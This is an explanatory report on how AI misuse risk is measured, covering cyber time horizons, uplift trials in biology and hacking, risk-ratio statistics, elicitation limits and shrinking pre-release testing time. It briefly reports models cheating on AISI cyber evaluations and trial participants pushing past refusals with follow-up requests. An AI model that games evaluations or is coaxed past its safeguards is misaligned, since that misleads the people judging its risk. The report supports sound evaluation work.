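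Results from Irregular, a security company that has worked with AISI, suggest that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into systems but hardly better at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular still judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

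Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR tries to remove such cases by having software and several people review suspicious runs before it calculates a horizon.

Token limits, by contrast, can make growth look slower than it is. AISI and Irregular found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than earlier practice allowed, whereas older models soon got stuck however many tokens they used, so a low limit holds back the newest models most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move, as well as how capable each model looks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that progress appears much faster with larger budgets,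 though newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks. The 4.7-month figure therefore applies to models on a tight budget. $168 is not much for access to a company's network, and serious attackers can spend more.

Sudden jumps are harder to interpret, because a modest and steady improvement can look like a new ability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. At 90% per step, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real models can retry a failed step. Knowing that the improvement was gradual is little help to defenders, who are affected by completed attacks and not by the average number of steps completed. But counting steps, as AISI did on "The Last Ones", can give earlier warning than counting completed attacks.

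Critics argue that this approach overstates what models can do outside tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 21 months at METR's recent rate, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks. The objection is a strong reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of any professional's work. It is weaker for hacking, which has a clearer goal than research, and "Zero Energy" at least required models to find their own way through an unfamiliar network.

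Evidence from real attacks is mixed. As of September 2026, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but the agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using widely available hacking software with cheap, often open-weight models to do familiar things faster and at lower cost.

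## How is a model's help with harmful tasks measured?

Most of the growth figures above come from models working alone. Misuse also involves a person, who may ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer or spoil an experiment that the model described correctly. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials that compare people who have the model with a control group that has existing tools such as internet search.

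Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance, while AISI applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next, with no people involved. People sometimes do worse with a model, although the word suggests that a model always helps.

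### From question sets to laboratories

Knowledge tests are the easiest way to gather evidence. A developer gives the model a fixed set of questions, often multiple-choice, and software can mark the answers within hours. Most of the work is writing the questions and finding out how well experts do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used several biology tests for which experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. These tests show whether a model has the knowledge, but not whether a beginner could get it from the model, since experts write the questions in technical language that a beginner may not know.

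In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. They can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed set of questions does not allow. A small team may need days or weeks, but there is no standard length. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, includes an invented report in which one dissenting employee wants another four to six weeks. Red-teaming usually has no control group, so it is weak evidence of what the model caused. An expert who gets a good plan from a model might have written an equally good one without it.

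Evaluators can also give the model a whole task to do alone, as in the capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges described earlier. A range can take months to build but is cheap to reuse. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a set of hacking challenges. Each challenge took less than an hour, and the whole set cost under $20. Such tests approximate what an unskilled person could achieve by handing the job to a model. They don't measure what a skilled person working with the model would add, and in biology they can't cover work done by hand.

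Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task. A trial that uses paper or computer tasks typically takes months to run and needs dozens of participants or more, for hours each. Zhang and colleagues used 57 novices and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Computer tasks closely resemble real hacking, but not real work in biology. Several specialists interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues thought writing a plan was a very doubtful substitute for carrying it out.

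The most expensive method is a laboratory trial, in which participants do real experiments with harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) scheduled 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions each over eight weeks, a total of nearly 24,000 hours. The results came out six months after the last session. Even this trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the separate tasks into one project.

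### The risk ratio

The usual summary of a trial is the risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it:

risk ratio = (a/n₁) ÷ (c/n₀)

Here, a is the number of people who succeed among the n₁ with the model, and c is the number who succeed among the n₀ in the control group. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means people did worse with it.

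In an invented trial, 8 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it. The ratio is 20% ÷ 10% = 2, so the model appears to double the chance of success. But if two fewer people had succeeded with the model and two more without it, the ratio would have been 1. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A standard approximation is:

ln(risk ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀)

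The square root is 0.57, and converting back from logarithms gives an interval from about 0.65 to 6.1. The result is compatible with anything from the model cutting success by about a third to multiplying it by about six.

When success is rare, 1/a and 1/c dominate the formula, so precision depends mainly on the number of successes and very little on the number of participants. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 10% to 20%, at the usual level of statistical significance. It needs about 2,300 in each group if the doubling is from 1% to 2%. A trial of the larger size, run for as long as Hong and colleagues' trial, would take more than 700,000 hours of laboratory time.

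Hong and colleagues ran into this problem in their own trial. They expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the main sequence of tasks. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people succeeded, which left roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial like that can easily miss a real effect, so finding no significant difference does not show that the model gave no uplift.

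(Odds are successes divided by failures, and some studies report an odds ratio instead of a risk ratio. The two are close when success is rare. If success rises from 30% to 60%, however, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 3.5, which can make the same result sound much more alarming.)

Researchers disagree about what to do when large trials are impractical. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the group size from 200 people to about 330. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they conclude that people and conditions vary too much for formal significance tests, and they prefer detailed records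 of what happens at each stage. Developers can use such records to find where a model helps and where a safeguard would do most good, but not to determine whether success has doubled or risen tenfold.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also want a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a control group that mostly succeeds leaves little room to measure uplift. A trial can give strong evidence even if nobody in the control group succeeds. If 10 of 40 people succeed with the model and none without it, the evidence is strong, although the risk ratio can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. Trials become uninformative when both groups nearly always fail.

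### Why compare with today's internet?

The control group needs access to today's internet because a would-be attacker already has it. If the control group had no internet access, the model would get credit for facts that anyone could find with a search engine. An old snapshot of the internet would cause a similar error, because the model would get credit for tutorials posted since then.

Today's internet contains AI, so researchers have to decide what to remove for these trials. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on participants' devices and the network. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. Both trials therefore measured what AI adds to an internet without AI, which fewer and fewer people work with.

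Some people are no longer willing to work without AI, even for a study. *Cyborg evals* cites a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they had held back some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The paper proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. This is more realistic and directly relevant to a release decision, but a series of such comparisons could hide a large cumulative increase. If each of four new models raised success by a factor of 1.3, no single trial would look dramatic, yet the combined factor would be about 2.9. An expert interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called this the "boiling frog" problem. Developers therefore also need to compare people who use AI with people who work without it, for as long as such studies remain possible.

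Keeping the control group from using a model is harder than keeping it from getting the drug in a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot at home. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Participants also know whether they have a model, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. The staff who judge the results can be kept from knowing which group each result came from. Hong and colleagues did this by having couriers collect samples from both groups and mix them before anyone assessed them.

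### Choices that move the result

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for a trial, so they use students, office workers or security professionals as substitutes. Novices usually have more room to improve than experts. If 80% of an expert control group succeeds, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.25, however good the model is. But novices may fail at a task that is hard enough to matter, with or without the model's help.

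Practice with AI also affects how much uplift a study finds. One researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI might show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Hong and colleagues gave both groups four hours of general training, which is less preparation than a determined attacker could manage. At Los Alamos, an expert helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by helping them word another question for the model. This kept the pilot moving, but it makes the success rates a poor guide to what people could do without the expert.

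Whether to test a model with its safeguards on depends on the purpose of the test. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards should turn them off, because otherwise a dangerous model could look harmless just because it refused to answer. To judge whether existing safeguards are good enough, the developer should leave them on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which approximates the help available to someone who has defeated those filters. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on, as an ordinary customer would find them.

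A longer trial gives people time to learn, but the model may change in the meantime. Hong and colleagues' participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so the results reflect a mixture of models. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. If the model changes for everyone at once, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result can't be attributed to a specific model.

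The last choice is which outcomes to count. Hong and colleagues mainly measured completion of three core tasks, but also set an easier milestone for each task and tracked 22 smaller steps. Measuring partial progress gives more information per participant and can reveal help that doesn't raise completion rates. It can also exaggerate the danger, because someone who gets further and then fails has still produced nothing. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting participants attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. This shows where people fail, but hides how the chances of failure compound over a whole task, as in the earlier 32-step example.

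### Trials in cybersecurity

Few published studies use human participants to measure how much AI models help people hack. The largest randomised study cited here is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which RAND ran for AISI. Its 157 participants attempted three multi-stage attacks in a test setting. Half had access to AI models, and the researchers compared novices with people who had technical skills. The models' safeguards stayed on, so the trial measured the models and their safeguards together. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

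In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing. They matched 40 people by experience into 20 pairs and randomly gave one person in each pair a model. Everyone had eight hours on an identical practice network. The researchers counted valid security findings and gave each between 1 and 8 points for severity, rather than recording a single pass or fail. They also counted actions against systems outside the permitted area. Finally, they ran the model alone, which is useful for distinguishing a model that helps people from one that could replace them.

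The table compares the five trials.

| Trial | Participants | Time each had | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | 39 four-hour sessions | Completing three core tasks |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory novices | About three days per attempt, two attempts | Completing a three-stage task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of biology tasks |
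| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | Up to eight hours | Completing three multi-stage attacks |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 people in matched pairs | Eight hours | Number and severity of security findings |

Other evidence is weaker. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a single undergraduate with no hacking experience. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a competition with 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the two groups may already have differed in skill or persistence, and adding more teams would not fix that.

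Control groups without AI are also becoming unrealistic in this field. In a separate survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with experience of penetration testing had used AI tools for it in the previous year. Human trials also go out of date quickly. Aguirre and colleagues began theirs in September 2025 and published it in May 2026. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber time horizon would have more than tripled over those eight months. Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from that trial to Claude Code, and published this cheap rerun less than a month after the trial appeared.

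### Why a weak test gives only a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it better instructions, software tools, more attempts or extra training. Completing a task shows that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may be due to either a lack of ability or a shortcoming in the test.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two tests of an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. In one published test, the model exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw. Project Naptime, a second team, gave it a better set-up, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Anyone relying on the first score would have badly underestimated a model that was already available.

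Barnett and Thiergart conclude that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because no method shows that testers have drawn out its full ability. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, set the more modest aim of reliable upper bounds within a given budget. That may be enough for some misuse decisions. To assess the danger from an amateur with a few hundred dollars, testers need to try harder than that amateur would, which is feasible. Matching the effort of a government's hacking unit is much harder. For an open-weight model, testers also have to allow for improvements people make after its release.

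Human trials have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The results apply to those users at that time, and later users may get more out of the same model.

### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold usually describes something people could do with a model, such as a novice making a weapon, and no test measures that directly. Developers therefore have to decide which results would count as evidence that a model has or has not reached the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues ask them to report in advance, where possible, what result would "rule in" a dangerous capability and what would "rule out" one.

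Inexpensive tests, such as question sets, are mostly useful for showing that a model lacks a harmful capability. If a model can't answer basic questions about a field, it probably can't guide a beginner through it, provided the testers drew out the model's full ability. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model can help, because carrying out a harmful task takes more than knowing the answers. Showing that a model has the capability requires harder and more realistic tests, such as a laboratory trial. As models reach top scores on the question sets, developers lose their least expensive way to show that a capability is absent, often before they have a test that could confirm it is present.

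The "cannot rule out" standard deals with this gap by having developers apply the stronger safeguards unless they can show that the model lacks the capability. The companies that added safeguards as a precaution in 2025 followed this reasoning, because they could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help.

Suppose the developer in the invented trial considers a threefold increase in success dangerous. The interval from 0.65 to 6.1 includes both 1 and 3, so the result is consistent with no effect and with a threefold increase. A developer that waits for proof of uplift would change nothing, whereas one that has to rule out a threefold increase would add safeguards. The second requirement gives developers a reason to pay for larger trials, because a narrower interval might let them relax the safeguards.

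The standard depends on good tests. If a developer makes little effort to elicit a capability, the model will get a low score, which can look like evidence that it lacks the capability. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to state how testers drew out the model's abilities, which safeguards were active, how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone disagreed. Even a careful trial can miss something if it studies only one route to the harm, because a model that does not help with that route may help a lot with another. Experts also have not agreed on how much uplift for novices is enough to matter, so the threefold threshold in the example would be the developer's judgement.

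## What have the uplift trials found, and why do they disagree?

Two trials published in February 2026 had seemingly contradictory results on whether AI models help novices with biology. Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI models were no more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues found that models made novices several times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks. Both trials used models from around the middle of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models in one trial don't fully explain the difference.

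### The early studies

The first studies tested whether a chatbot could help someone plan a biological attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies, including a 2023 classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues in which chatbots gave about three groups relevant dual-use information. The exercise produced no controlled estimate of uplift, so it could not show whether the groups would have found the same information without a chatbot.

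RAND and OpenAI published studies with control groups in 2024. RAND had 15 teams plan hypothetical attacks, some with a model and the web and others with the web alone. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that if the model had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was also not significant. A trial of Anthropic's Claude 3 with 30 experts gave a similar result.

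Anthropic's 2025 trials, which covered plans for acquiring biological weapons, found larger effects. The comparison of studies gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants. Better models probably account for some of the change since 2024, but the tasks and the grading also differed.

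The null results from 2024 are very weak evidence of how much a model could help a planner in late 2026, because the models tested came out before leading systems overtook experts on AISI's biology questions. None of these studies required anyone to carry out a plan.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In Hong and colleagues' trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices attempted the laboratory work themselves. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have almost erased the difference. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

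Hardly anyone had expected so few successes. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents forecast success rates of 27% with models and 12% without, overestimating both the novices' skill and how much the models would help.

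Results on the separate tasks were more favourable to the models. The five tasks were a preliminary exercise in measuring liquids, three core tasks and a final measurement task. People with models succeeded more often on every task except DNA assembly, where the control group did slightly better. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, narrowly missing statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in success rates was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

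Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This analysis is more informative than the raw completion rates, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test because the researchers did it after seeing the data.

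At 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people succeeded with models than without. The steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already completed the first five, so a few persistent people can raise the success rate throughout a series. This makes the result weaker evidence than it would be if each step were an independent coin toss, in which case 21 or more heads would come up only about five times in a million. There is still decent evidence of a modest benefit, because an analysis that allows for the dependence gives probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

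The Los Alamos pilot from December 2025 is weak evidence in the same direction. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its users' favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's final total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two.

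The pilot's observations are more useful than its totals. In an early version of the study, a model that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided such errors, but people lost time reading its long answers.

### Biology at a computer

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than controls, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio; accuracy itself somewhat more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with models did better than controls on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and beat experts on three of the four with expert scores. On a virology test, for example, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models.

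Novices using models in the trial often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models only 25.3%. The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model may be especially useful on open-ended questions. However, the result is poor evidence that people add much, because this was one of two tests whose questions a few participants found online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on it early for that reason.

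The results for six of the eight task sets come from ten people without a scientific background, who alternated between working with and without models. The other cohort had 47 people with scientific or technical training and Python experience, each of whom typically did one coding task. Participants knew whether they had a model, and the models changed during the study, though only 11% of participants used the most important new one, Claude Opus 4. These are good reasons to distrust the exact size of the effect, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

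Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure doesn't measure how often safeguards worked, because participants may not have mentioned a refusal or may never have triggered one.

AISI found a similar effect on a different task, writing laboratory protocols. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Two organisations have therefore found that models greatly improve what beginners can write about biology.

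The table gives the main results for which both groups' success rates are available.

| Study and outcome | With models | Without | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, whole task at first attempt | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy over all tasks | Over 17% | About 5% | About 3.5 |
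| Zhang and colleagues, virology test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |

### Hacking trials

In the RAND trial for AISI, models raised the completion rate on the easiest of the three attacks by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without a model. Aguirre and colleagues found that most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with a model, but that difference was not significant either.

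The models helped novices most at the beginning of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest the models gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to carry on. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in the laboratory, where people with models started more tasks and got further but did not finish more often.

The difference was larger in the hacking competition, which did not assign teams at random. About 73% of teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Help Net Security reports that the advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams.

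RAND's follow-up has already superseded its trial. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that AI as of April 2026 had made offensive hacking much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people with no special expertise. Their agent tests had no human participants, but they suggest that a novice who can hand over the whole job to AI no longer needs to learn the skills that most of the trial's participants lacked.

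### Why the results differ

Chance might seem the simplest explanation, since Hong and colleagues' trial had too few successes to detect even a large effect reliably. To check this, the two headline figures have to be in the same units. An odds ratio converts to a risk ratio as follows:

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

Here p₀ is the control group's success rate. With p₀ at 5%, Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 becomes about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3. The pooled laboratory estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the two intervals just overlap. By a rough calculation, if the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in 70 such pairs of studies. Low statistical power explains why the laboratory result is so imprecise, but probably not the whole disagreement.

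Differences in safeguards do not explain the disagreement. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, while Zhang and colleagues' participants used ordinary models, so any effect of the safeguards should have made the uplift larger in the laboratory trial.

The trials' different endpoints explain much more of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, and the novices without models mostly didn't know enough to give good ones. In the laboratory trial, the control group had eight weeks to search, watch videos and try again. Hong and colleagues found that people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but both groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. Given enough time, the control group could find online much of what the models supplied.

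One of Zhang and colleagues' own results supports this. The researchers gave all participants in a long virology design task the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared (53.4% with models, 58.2% without). The comparison had other flaws, including some refusals and a missing section in the instructions. Still, it suggests models help less once people have found the right source. In the other computer tasks, the control group's scores barely improved over time, so time alone did not close the gap.

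#### How much does hands-on skill matter?

Many biologists expect written advice to be of limited use in a laboratory because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing. For example, a model can describe healthy cells, but a beginner still has to recognise them. Consistent with this view, participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

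The results for individual tasks fit less well with the idea that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and models made the clearest difference on this task. Models helped least with assembling DNA, part of which people do at a computer. If the explanation were right, the pattern should have been closer to the reverse.

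A reanalysis from November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, helps explain why. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the participants who had access to models. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials for the DNA task, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 77 people began the final hands-on stage with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

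The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and then done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded, twice the actual number. This calculation is optimistic because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also doesn't estimate uplift, which would require the same count for the control group. But it suggests that a good part of the failure was due to the models' advice rather than the novices' laboratory work.

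*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, goes further. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so beginners' inexperience is weak protection. SecureBio staff also worked on Zhang and colleagues' study and on the reanalysis, so the three are less independent than they appear. Hong and colleagues' trial is evidence against this argument, because about 94% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide what they were doing.

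#### Weak prompting and older models

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with models working alone is the best evidence that novices use models badly. Many participants checked the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the checking evidently replaced right answers with wrong ones. Participants with models were also right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident, and in a laboratory a confident mistake can waste days of work.

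It is less clear that more practice would have helped in Hong and colleagues' trial. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more photographs, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows whether using a model more helps, because participants chose how much to use it. A determined participant may ask more questions and also work harder, while a struggling one may ask more because the experiment is going badly.

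The effect of poor prompting depends on the age of the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models coped much worse with poorly written questions than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A novice in 2026 may therefore get better help without writing better questions. Rodriguez and colleagues expect a future trial to find greater uplift. That prediction is well founded but unconfirmed, because their reanalysis tested the models' advice and not new participants.

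### Do benchmarks overstate the danger, or do trials understate it?

The case against using benchmarks to predict what beginners can do with AI starts from a large gap between benchmark scores and trial results. METR (2026), in a post on lessons from the laboratory trial, recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Months later, in the trial, novices with o3 and other leading models did no better than the control group at completing the core tasks.

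Part of the mismatch arises because experts, not beginners, write the questions. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), OpenAI adds that existing tests often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI made a new test from 100 routine tasks with raw data. It should be more realistic, but because it tests AI agents, it still won't show what a beginner would do with their advice.

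The opposing case is that the trials studied the wrong people and that the models they tested are now out of date. A trained biologist can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a newer trial in which PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. However, even the best plans were not fully viable, and the trial did not test whether participants could carry them out.

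AI may also help experienced scientists in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a standard DNA procedure 79 times as efficient. That figure measures the procedure's efficiency, not how many more people could carry it out. Still, the model gave valuable advice in the same broad area of work where Hong and colleagues' participants had received wrong answers. The laboratory trials covered only novices, so the size of the uplift for experts at the bench remains unknown.

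Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different uses of the evidence. A high benchmark score is a bad estimate of a beginner's chance of success, and a null result from mid-2025 is a bad estimate of the help available at the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. For a decision about safeguards, relying on the old null result is now the more dangerous mistake. The reanalysis traced some of the failures to specific errors that newer models avoid, and the hacking trial shows that a reassuring result can quickly become outdated.

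The newest biology trial doesn't fill the gap. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published results from a planning exercise with 20 novices, ten using its Beam model and ten using Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the groups and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion does not follow, because everyone in the study had a model. The trial could not show how much either model helped beyond what the internet offers, and two equally dangerous models would have produced the same result. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

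## How long does testing take, and how much time do testers get?

Hong and colleagues began their laboratory trial on June 26, 2025, and published it 237 days (about 7.8 months) later, on February 18, 2026. In that time, AI ability would roughly double in a field where it doubles every 8 months, and would grow to about 3.2 times its starting level in one where it doubles every 4.7 months. Both rates come from cybersecurity. Nobody has measured one for biology, so these factors illustrate how much ability can grow during a slow study in a fast-moving field. They are not estimates of how much biology models improved over those months.

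Laboratory work took only eight weeks of the delay, and more money would not have shortened it much because cells grow at their own speed. The six months between the last session and publication are easier to cut. If the researchers had released their main results two weeks after the last session, the delay would have been 70 days, and growth over that period at the faster rate would have been 1.4-fold instead of 3.2-fold. The 237 days leave out all the preparation, though, and OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had already been available for ten weeks when the trial began.

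### Days instead of weeks

People who test unreleased models work to much shorter deadlines. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. The Financial Times had already reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for safety tests, down from several months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its launch in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

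This evidence is anecdotal, and testers have an interest in asking for more time, but the two accounts agree despite being 15 months apart. A few days is enough time for a set of questions that software can mark, but not for any of the human trials described earlier or for a specialist who needs two months to find something.

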